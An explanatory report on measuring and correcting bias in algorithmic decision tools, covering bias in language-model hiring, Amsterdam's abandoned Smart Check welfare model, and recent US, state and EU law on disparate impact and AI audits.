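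But such a trial needs many decision-makers, which would have ruled it out in a court with one judge. It is also less precise for the same number of cases, which makes changes in gaps between groups even harder to detect. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 took any account of how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

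## Attempts to make a tool less unequal

An agency or firm that finds a disparity in its tool can abandon the tool or try to correct the disparity. The table lists five kinds of correction, each with its main drawback or legal risk.

| Correction | How it works | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choose another target | The model predicts something that reflects need or merit more equally, such as illness instead of spending | It gets worse at predicting the old target, which may also matter to the owner |
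| Reweight the training data | Some past cases count for more in training and others for less | The correction can misfire if new cases differ from past ones |
| Constrain training | Training penalises gaps between groups as well as errors | Accuracy may fall, and gaps can return with real applicants, as they did at pymetrics |
| Set thresholds by group | Each group has its own cut-off | People with the same score get different results because of their group, which is often illegal |
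| Search among models | The developer builds many models of similar accuracy and picks the least unequal | The search costs time and has no obvious end |

*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of how lenders test their models, explains that American lenders may not base decisions on traits such as race. That makes setting different thresholds for different groups the riskiest option legally. Reweighting, constrained training and searching need group data only during development, so their legal position is less clear. In hiring, the Justice Department now holds that federal guidelines on unequal outcomes are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Employers need to test for such outcomes to know what to correct, but the department's position could complicate their decisions about whether to keep testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ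 Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

### Searching for a less unequal model

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose 200 people from each of groups A and B apply for loans, and a lender has two models to choose from. Each model would approve 200 people, 60 of whom would default. The first would approve 120 people from A and 80 from B, which gives an impact ratio (B's approval rate divided by A's) of 0.67. The second would approve 104 from A and 96 from B, a ratio of 0.92. The lender could use the second model to make approval rates more equal without making more bad loans.

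*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) holds that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists, and proposes that the law require a reasonable search for one. Such a model may be only slightly less discriminatory, though. It must also serve the firm's goals equally well to count as an alternative in an American disparate-impact case, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), and a lender may have goals besides accuracy.

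Lenders' searches for fairer models vary a lot. Some people interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one whose performance fell within a tolerance of 1% to 2%. Other companies did much less, and participants complained that regulators had never said exactly how to test for disparities. Most searches adjust one type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes comparing different types as well, using mortgage lending as an example.

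Sceptics object that a search could go on for ever, because the next model might always be a little fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) presents statistical tools for estimating the benefit of further searching. A lender should also check the chosen model on applicants whose data was not used in the search, because even if 1,000 models were equally fair, one would look fairest on the test data by chance.

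### Correcting a language model

An employer that uses a commercial chatbot usually can't retrain it, which rules out most of the corrections above. It can add an instruction not to discriminate or remove identifying details from the file. With an open model, it can also edit the model's internal representations. Where instructions have failed, removing names and editing internal representations have each closed most of the gap between groups. But a CV without a name still contains clues to identity, and the best result for editing internal representations comes from one study.

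Developers can retrain their models, but this doesn't necessarily help every group. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares ten pairs of models before and after alignment, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms. Earlier work on why hiring bias changed direction had not made this comparison. Alignment increased the models' preference for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. Across all the aligned models, women were 13% more likely than otherwise identical men to get a yes, Black candidates were 8% more likely than white ones, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely than others.

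Those increases look less dramatic beside the increase for qualifications, to which the models gave almost no weight before alignment either. Alignment raised the weight they gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%, compared with 396% for sex, 413% for race and 152% for disability. Much of the change may therefore come from the models learning to use the information in a candidate's file at all. In the one model family with fully open training data, material about disability was scarcer than material about sex or race, which might explain why disabled candidates missed out.

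#### Telling the model not to discriminate

The realistic hiring prompts described earlier included an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four versions of it, from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles, and gaps still reached 15 percentage points with some combinations of model, context and instruction.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found much the same in Japanese. They gave five models 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. When the researchers told the models to ignore names and sex, the gap was 0.14, a reduction that could be due to chance, though they tried only one wording of the instruction.

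In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) told Gemma 2B, a very small model, not to discriminate when hiring, and its measured racial bias more than doubled. Stronger wording brought the bias to zero, but only because the model then rejected every applicant.

An instruction can also narrow the average gap between groups while making individual decisions worse. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and sex. They measured answers in log-odds, a scale on which a shift of 1 multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.7. Instructions mostly narrowed GPT-4.1's average gaps between groups but moved its answers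 further from those it gave without the information. The average distance was 3.9 with race and sex added and no instruction, 4.9 with an instruction not to discriminate, and 9.2 with an instruction to answer as if it didn't know the person's race or sex.

#### Hiding who the person is

When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced each name with a privacy marker, the gap between men and women almost vanished. This was almost inevitable, because the male and female versions of each CV were now identical. But the marker also led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the redacted files, so an employer who used it to protect candidates could have lost many of them.

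A model can remove details such as race and sex itself, then send the question to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the original file. Christian and Mazor gave models this option. When told to ignore race and sex, GPT-4.1 used it in only 24% of cases, and a third of those messages still contained "he" or "she". When the researchers supplied a properly blinded copy's answer, the models mostly adopted it. An employer could get the same protection more simply by redacting the file first.

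Real CVs contain other clues, though. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 nameless CVs for jobs in Singapore, changing only languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested could identify ethnicity and sex almost perfectly. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed sex. When 18 models compared each variant with a version that had none of these details, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Variants suggesting Chinese men did best, and those suggesting Indian candidates did worst. Asking the models for reasons before their verdict didn't reliably help.

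These clues were deliberately stereotyped, and some may be relevant to the job, as an engineering firm might reasonably value a robotics club. But the ranking of groups was similar across occupations. In the four models tested with only the language changed, the Chinese version won most often, though none of the adverts asked for a language.

#### Editing the model from inside

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers over texts about white people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the averages gives a direction that tracks race. They then moved every representation to the midpoint along that direction:

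edited representation = original − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If the white average along this direction is 4 and the Black average is 2, the edit sets everyone's value to 3 and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. The same edit was made for sex.

In four open models, this edit cut the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to less than 1. It worked with employers' details, with strict selection, and when a college was the only clue to race. It also worked on real CVs, although the researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. An employer can't apply it to a commercial model it can reach only over the internet, and the researchers tested only two races and two sexes.

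Other teams have had less success. Nguyen and Tan used a different method to find where Gemma 2B represents race, and editing that part cut its bias by 37% to 57%. The edit could fail when they changed the format of the prompt or stated race outright. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found an internal feature that responded both to mentions of Black patients and to words such as "cocaine". When they asked a small model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes cut this to 64%, and switching off the feature cut it to 46%. But switching it off didn't reliably reduce bias on more realistic tasks using patients' notes.

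### Amsterdam's Smart Check

None of those language-model corrections faced real applicants. Amsterdam's did. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 earlier investigations, hoping to investigate fewer people while finding more faulty applications. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version, with base rates calculated from them:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
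| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |

The base rates can be calculated from the other rows. Of the Dutch applicants, 34.6% were flagged, and 39.6% of those were false positives, so 13.7% of all Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged. These were 25.9% of the Dutch applicants who didn't warrant investigation, so 13.7 ÷ 25.9, or 53%, of all Dutch applicants didn't warrant it and 47% did. For non-Dutch applicants, the same calculation gives 17.7 ÷ 43.9, or 40%, who didn't warrant investigation and 60% who did.

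How unfair the model looks depends on the measure used. Among applicants with sound applications, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. As a share of all applicants in each group, wrongful flags were about 30% more common among non-Dutch applicants. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Because the groups' base rates differed so much, no realistic correction could have equalised every measure.

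#### What the city chose to equalise

Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. It reasoned that an investigation without cause harms the person investigated, so every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it saw this as a measure of the model's efficiency more than of its effect on vulnerable people.

A drawback of this choice is that non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong could still be more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. If 14% of each whole group had been wrongly flagged, the false positive rates would have been about 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch ones, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had sound applications.

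#### Reweighting the past

Before deploying the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

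The city corrected only for nationality. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among cases that hadn't, it did the opposite. Suppose the training data contain 100 people from each group, and 45 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western cases warranted investigation. If each of the 45 counts as about 1.17 people and each of the 60 as 0.875, both groups have 52.5 such cases. The remaining cases are weighted so that each group still adds up to 100. The model is then less likely to treat anything linked to nationality as a warning sign.

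In tests, the gap by nationality almost disappeared, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often.

#### The pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The gaps by sex and nationality reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem. That November, the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the project.

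Investigations probably rose because more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data overestimates how likely an application is to warrant investigation. If exactly half of the training cases were positive, 7% of real applications are, and nothing else differs, a score at the city's threshold of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of only about 9%. The odds at that score are 1.27 in the training data, but 1.27 × (0.07 ÷ 0.93), or about 0.1, among real applications. To flag only people with a real probability of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

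A low threshold doesn't explain why the gaps changed direction. Perhaps nationality was more strongly linked to faulty applications in the old investigations than among ordinary applicants, in which case reweighting would have overcorrected. Chance could also explain the change. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, that 22% relative difference could easily be luck.

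The investigators may have contributed too. Caseworkers under the old process had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often, as in the pilot. If investigators were more willing to clear those groups, any method of choosing whom to investigate would appear to wrongly flag them more often. The data can't separate these explanations.

#### Limits of the audit

Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering, but it had to trust the figures. The city couldn't recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain. The totals also covered only one trait at a time, so they can't show how the model treated, for example, women with a migration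 background.

### Whether such a tool can be made fair

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about that gap. He argued that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off, and that fixing that might leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off. He also doubts that a government may legitimately use past data to judge what its citizens will do. A year before the pilot, the Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, called for the project to end. It thought it was disproportionate to screen everyone when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

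Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model. According to the Pulitzer Center, Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, notes that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

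De Zwart's point about ever smaller groups is sound, but it applies to caseworkers as well, and their decisions are harder to test. It means that no tool can be fair to every possible group on every measure, but a tool could still be fairer than the process it replaces. Better results wouldn't answer his objection about legitimacy, because someone who thinks the state shouldn't profile welfare applicants has no reason to change their mind if error rates match across groups.

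Amsterdam tried one correction on one model for a few months, which is too little to condemn the whole approach. But the failure may not have been fixable either. The number of flags was easy to correct, but nobody established why the gaps reversed, so nobody knows whether another year would have closed them or moved them again. The city spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for outside consultants, and had hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. In live use, the model was hardly better than the city's staff at finding faulty applications, so even a modest risk of new disparities was hard to justify.

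De Zwart suggested that the technology could also help find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a tool could have unequal error rates too, and groups that it overlooked would lose out. But a person it wrongly flagged might get an unnecessary letter rather than be investigated.

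## Law and policy

Amsterdam tested its tool and dropped it without a court order. To get the same care from less willing organisations, lawmakers have let people sue over unequal results, required audits, or imposed duties on those who build or use the tools. Since 2025, the US government has turned against lawsuits over unequal effects, Colorado has repealed its main AI law before it took effect, and the European Union has postponed its own rules. Older accounts of upcoming legal requirements are therefore often wrong.

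### Liability for unequal effects

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that has unequal effects. A disparate-impact claim does not require proof of intent, so it is the natural claim to bring against software. Most developers leave race and sex out of the inputs, and unequal results can occur without anyone intending them.

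The disparate-impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Although lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, the Supreme Court ruled against the company under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Four federal agencies then wrote the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, and Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991. This history appears in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 that would eliminate most of the doctrine.

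A case has three steps, and the opinion makes each of them harder for the person suing.

| Step | Title VII | The Justice Department's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The applicant's case | A particular practice causes a disparity | The applicant must plead facts showing that this practice, and not outside factors, caused it |
| 2. The employer's defence | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Any rational business purpose is enough, and courts presume that tests are job-related |
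| 3. The applicant's answer | The employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact | The alternative must work just as well and cost no more, and reasonable doubt favours the employer |

Suppose a screening tool scores applicants by how closely they resemble the firm's current staff, and it recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. Under the 1978 guidelines, the firm would normally need a study showing that the scores relate to job performance. On the Justice Department's reading, a court would presume that relationship. The applicants would then have to produce another model that works as well, costs no more and produces a smaller racial disparity, although the vendor has the data they would need to build one.

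#### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority in Executive Order 14281. According to Bloomberg Government, the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using disparate impact in their civil rights enforcement.

The change in lending goes further because it alters a binding rule. Since 21 July 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has not recognised disparate-impact claims. Deliberate discrimination in lending remains illegal, including when a lender chooses a proxy for that purpose. But a lender now has less reason to look for a fairer model if its current one unintentionally rejects Black applicants more often.

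People who deal with courts, hospitals and welfare offices already had weaker protection than job applicants. Title VI of the same 1964 Act covers organisations that receive federal money, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue under it over unintended effects. Only agencies could enforce the rules on unintended effects, and the Justice Department removed those rules from its regulations in December 2025. If a score understates Black patients' needs without using race, as Obermeyer and colleagues found, American patients will therefore find it much harder to challenge legally than a rejected job applicant would in a similar case.

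#### The government's argument and the replies

The Office of Legal Counsel observes that nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than another. An employer that fears being sued over a racial gap in hiring can protect itself by adjusting its decisions until the results look balanced, which means deciding partly by race. The Office argues that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government also can't push private employers to do so.

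The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it, denying promotions to people who had earned them. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that disparate impact is valid only as a tool for exposing likely intentional discrimination. It takes this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act similarly.

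Defenders of the doctrine answer that Congress chose it. They argue that the 1991 amendment requires business *necessity*, which implies more than a rational purpose. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court also imposed liability even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office accepts this but thinks the finding of no intent was doubtful, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect.

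*Ricci* can support either side. New Haven lost because it had no strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable, so the law already punishes an employer that throws out a fair test for fear of a lawsuit. The Office correctly replies that New Haven still felt the pressure, but its opinion relies on court cases and legal scholarship and doesn't measure how often employers respond to the threat of liability by favouring a race and how often by finding a better test.

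The opinion also makes it unclear whether a firm may search for a less unequal model. It treats even race-neutral steps as intentional discrimination if their purpose is "altering racial balance", which arguably describes building a thousand models and picking the one with the smallest racial gap. Yet it also treats refusing to adopt an equally good, less unequal alternative as evidence of hidden intent. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court accepted that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all groups before they give it. Choosing among models before release looks more like designing a test than discarding its results, but no court has settled the matter.

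#### Does liability work?

The evidence on the effect of liability is indirect, because none of the studies described so far compares similar tools with and without the threat of a lawsuit. Pymetrics constrained its hiring models to meet the four-fifths rule, and lenders searched for fairer models, at least partly because of the law. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had sought audits in recent years, and some employers' attitudes seem to have changed since the government's did. This suggests that liability leads firms to test their tools. It is weaker evidence that liability narrows gaps between groups, since pymetrics' models still had adverse impact in dozens of positions.

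#### What survives

The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts. Job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and a judge may ignore the opinion's reading of that law. The opinion expressly does not address age discrimination, because the Constitution treats age differently from race.

The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims, though with limits that the Justice Department now relies on. Because the Act covers home loans, people refused a mortgage can still bring a federal disparate-impact claim, which is no longer available to people refused a car loan.

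State law matters more as federal enforcement shrinks. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if the effect is unintended, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected trait. Under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, an employer's testing for bias is relevant to its defence against a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to run tests they might otherwise avoid for fear of the results.

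#### The 1978 guidelines and the demographic reports

The EEOC plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, but as of early December 2026 there were no reports that it had done so. Its agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). In the latest reported step, the agency sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. In October, the EEOC also withdrew its 2012 guidance on applicants' arrest and conviction records, effective immediately.

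If the guidelines were withdrawn, employers could still be sued, but they would lose the officially approved method of proving that a test is job-related. The National Law Review says courts may continue to use the guidelines' principles, and it advises employers to keep their validation studies.

A separate proposal would end the annual reports that employers with at least 100 staff have filed since 1966. These reports give the number of workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories, according to Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. The EEOC voted two to one for the proposal in July, and the comment period closed on 24 August. No final rule had been reported by early December, though the EEOC calls the proposal its key regulatory priority.

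The EEOC (2026) argues that employers' demographic reports make them classify people by race even when there is no allegation against them, and may tempt them to discriminate to improve their figures. It also considers the reporting burden too heavy; an earlier official estimate put it at 5.2 million hours and about $273 million a year. Critics quoted in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) call the reports a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The EEOC has used them to set priorities and inform some investigations.

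It could still demand such data while investigating a complaint. But someone has to complain first, and an applicant rejected by software sees only their own rejection, not any pattern across applicants.

These reports matter less for audits of hiring tools than the attention they get would suggest. They count employees, not applicants, so nobody could calculate a tool's impact ratio from them. A third, less noticed proposal would end the guidelines' requirement that employers keep the records an auditor needs to analyse their selection methods by race, sex and ethnicity.

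### Suing the company that makes the tool

An employer that buys screening software may know little about how it works, and the vendor that built it does not make the hiring decisions. *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023, tests whether the vendor can be held liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that Workday's software, which employers use to manage applications, screened them out because of race, age or disability.

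The court first had to decide whether a statute written for employers could apply to Workday, a software company. It found that Workday was not an "employment agency", because it didn't recruit candidates. But Workday could be an employer's "agent", because its customers had plausibly delegated to it their usual job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

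In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed as a collective action that people aged 40 or over can opt into. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at this stage. After the two sides have exchanged evidence, the court examines more closely whether the claims belong together, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reports Workday's statement that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in the relevant period.

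#### The June 2026 ruling

On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused most of Workday's request to throw out the latest version of the lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes two results that matter beyond this case.

Workday argued that California's discrimination law doesn't protect people outside the state who apply for jobs outside it. The judge disagreed, because the applicants allege that Workday designed, trained and ran the tools at its California headquarters. Workday also argued that it couldn't be liable if the employer wasn't. She rejected this too, because under California law an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. If higher courts agree, one state's law could apply to hiring across the country when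 the vendor is based in that state, regardless of federal policy on disparate impact.

The other concerns proxies. One applicant, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software can infer illness from gaps in a person's employment history. Workday objected only that she had added this claim improperly, so the judge allowed it without deciding whether it was convincing. A swap test would miss this kind of disparity. Workday says publicly that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", but an employment history can be both a qualification and a clue to someone's health.

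The judge dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants and another about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

#### The fight over the group

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse new nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that no evidence shows its AI scored the people in the collective. The case concerns three features, which compare CVs with job adverts, measure how well an application fits a post, or find past applicants for recruiters. Workday adds that two companies built the features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to set them up. No ruling on these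 requests had been reported by early December.

This legal argument is about procedure, but it depends on which applicants are measured together. If every customer's tool behaves differently, a pooled figure for millions of applicants could be as misleading as the pooled pymetrics figures. But applicants who must sue one employer at a time may never have enough cases to prove anything. It probably makes sense to measure a group between these extremes, such as everyone scored by the same feature with similar settings, but only Workday's records can show who those people are.

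No court has decided whether Workday's tools have unequal effects. There have been few similar lawsuits, partly because applicants often don't know that an employer used AI.

### Compulsory audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited even if no one has sued. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish the selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though anyone who sued could use that ratio as evidence. The law doesn't cover age or disability, two of the main traits at issue in the Workday case.

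Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it. Under the city's rules, this means that the score must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or overrule the human decision. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters give the score less weight than that, and nobody outside can check. Firms with bad results have the strongest reason to reach this conclusion, so the published audits probably make the tools look better than they are.

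Enforcement has also been weak. In a December 2025 audit, New York's State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Even with full compliance, pooled data could hide adverse impact in individual positions. An auditor may combine records from many employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling is useful because a small firm may have too few applicants for a meaningful test. But pymetrics' pooled figures would have looked acceptable in a published audit and been of no use to a Black applicant for one of the positions with adverse impact.

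New York's law therefore provides little evidence on whether audits reduce disparities. It mainly shows that an audit law can fail before the effect of audits can be measured if firms decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

### Colorado's move from care to notice

Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024. It covered AI used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and users of these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, including unlawful unequal effects. Users would also have had to assess their systems regularly, explain adverse decisions, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the law.

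The law never took effect. Legislators delayed it to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a disclosure law that starts on 1 January 2027. So there is no evidence on how the duty of care would have worked, and sources that describe the original law as the first comprehensive American AI law in operation are mistaken.

A duty of care makes the organisation look for disparities, which is sensible because it has everybody's records. But the duty is vague, and a firm can't easily tell how much testing is reasonable, as participants in the study of fair lending complained. Disclosure is cheaper and clearer, but it leaves the affected person to act on the information. Someone who learns that software contributed to her rejection still can't tell whether it rejects people like her more often.

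Notice can still help indirectly by telling applicants what screened them, which removes one obstacle to lawsuits like Mobley's. But this only matters where applicants can still sue under a law against unequal effects, so a state that relies on disclosure gets less protection from it as federal disparate-impact law narrows.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates tools before they go into use. Its high-risk category covers most systems that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness, decide who qualifies for public benefits, prioritise emergency patients or assess the risk of reoffending. Developers of these systems must check their training data for likely biases, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's rights before first using one.

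The AI Act also addresses the lack of group data that hampers many audits. European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. The Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must protect the data, limit access to it and delete it once they have finished. The Act does not require developers to collect such data, so a developer that never asked about ethnicity still has no ethnicity data to use in tests.

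The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026, the date given in older sources. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until someone changes their design significantly, so the delay also increases the number of tools that can avoid the rules for years.

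Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. A score that supports a human judgment based on facts about actual criminal activity remains legal, so the ban would not obviously cover tools like COMPAS.

Nobody has yet had to follow the Act's high-risk duties, so it is unknown whether they will reduce disparities. That will depend largely on how strictly technical standards define a bias check. The Act doesn't say which measure of disparity to use, and a developer who is free to choose can usually find one that makes its tool look acceptable.

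### Requiring a human decision

The AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems, and Colorado's abandoned law would have offered human review on appeal. European data protection law has long restricted decisions made entirely by machine, and in 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender draws heavily on it. That ruling fits the evidence better than a rule that any human sign-off would satisfy. Reviewers in the experiments and the hospital audit described earlier left most of a tool's bias in place, whereas child-protection teams seem to have used information that the score lacked. A requirement for human review is therefore likely to help where reviewers know something the tool doesn't and have the time and authority to act on it, but elsewhere it may mostly provide a person to blame for bad decisions. Lawmakers could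 find out whether review is helping by requiring organisations to record every override and to publish the tool's recommendations and the final decisions separately for each group.

### Access for researchers and testing by position

Lawmakers could give researchers the right of access that Bommasani and colleagues suggest, on terms like those of their contract with pymetrics. That contract prevented other researchers from checking the results later. Lawmakers could make such checks possible by also providing a secure place to analyse the data.

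A right for researchers to access firms' records is of little use if those records lack demographic data. Most applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, and a firm that expects researchers to examine its records may decide to record even less. A right of access would need to come with a duty to keep demographic data, with limits on its use, but the US government is moving away from such a duty.

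The same audit gives good reason to test each position separately and not just each vendor. This is difficult because even the large gap in the earlier example took about 170 applicants from each group to detect reliably. An employer that gets 40 Black applicants a year for a position would need more than four years to reach that number, and may well have replaced the tool by then.

A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring separate results for positions with many applicants and combining smaller positions that use the same model. The auditor would calculate the gap within each position and then average the gaps, instead of pooling all the applicants first. That way, a gap couldn't appear just because demographic groups apply for different jobs. Gaps in opposite directions would still cancel out, so the auditor would also have to publish how much the gaps vary between positions.
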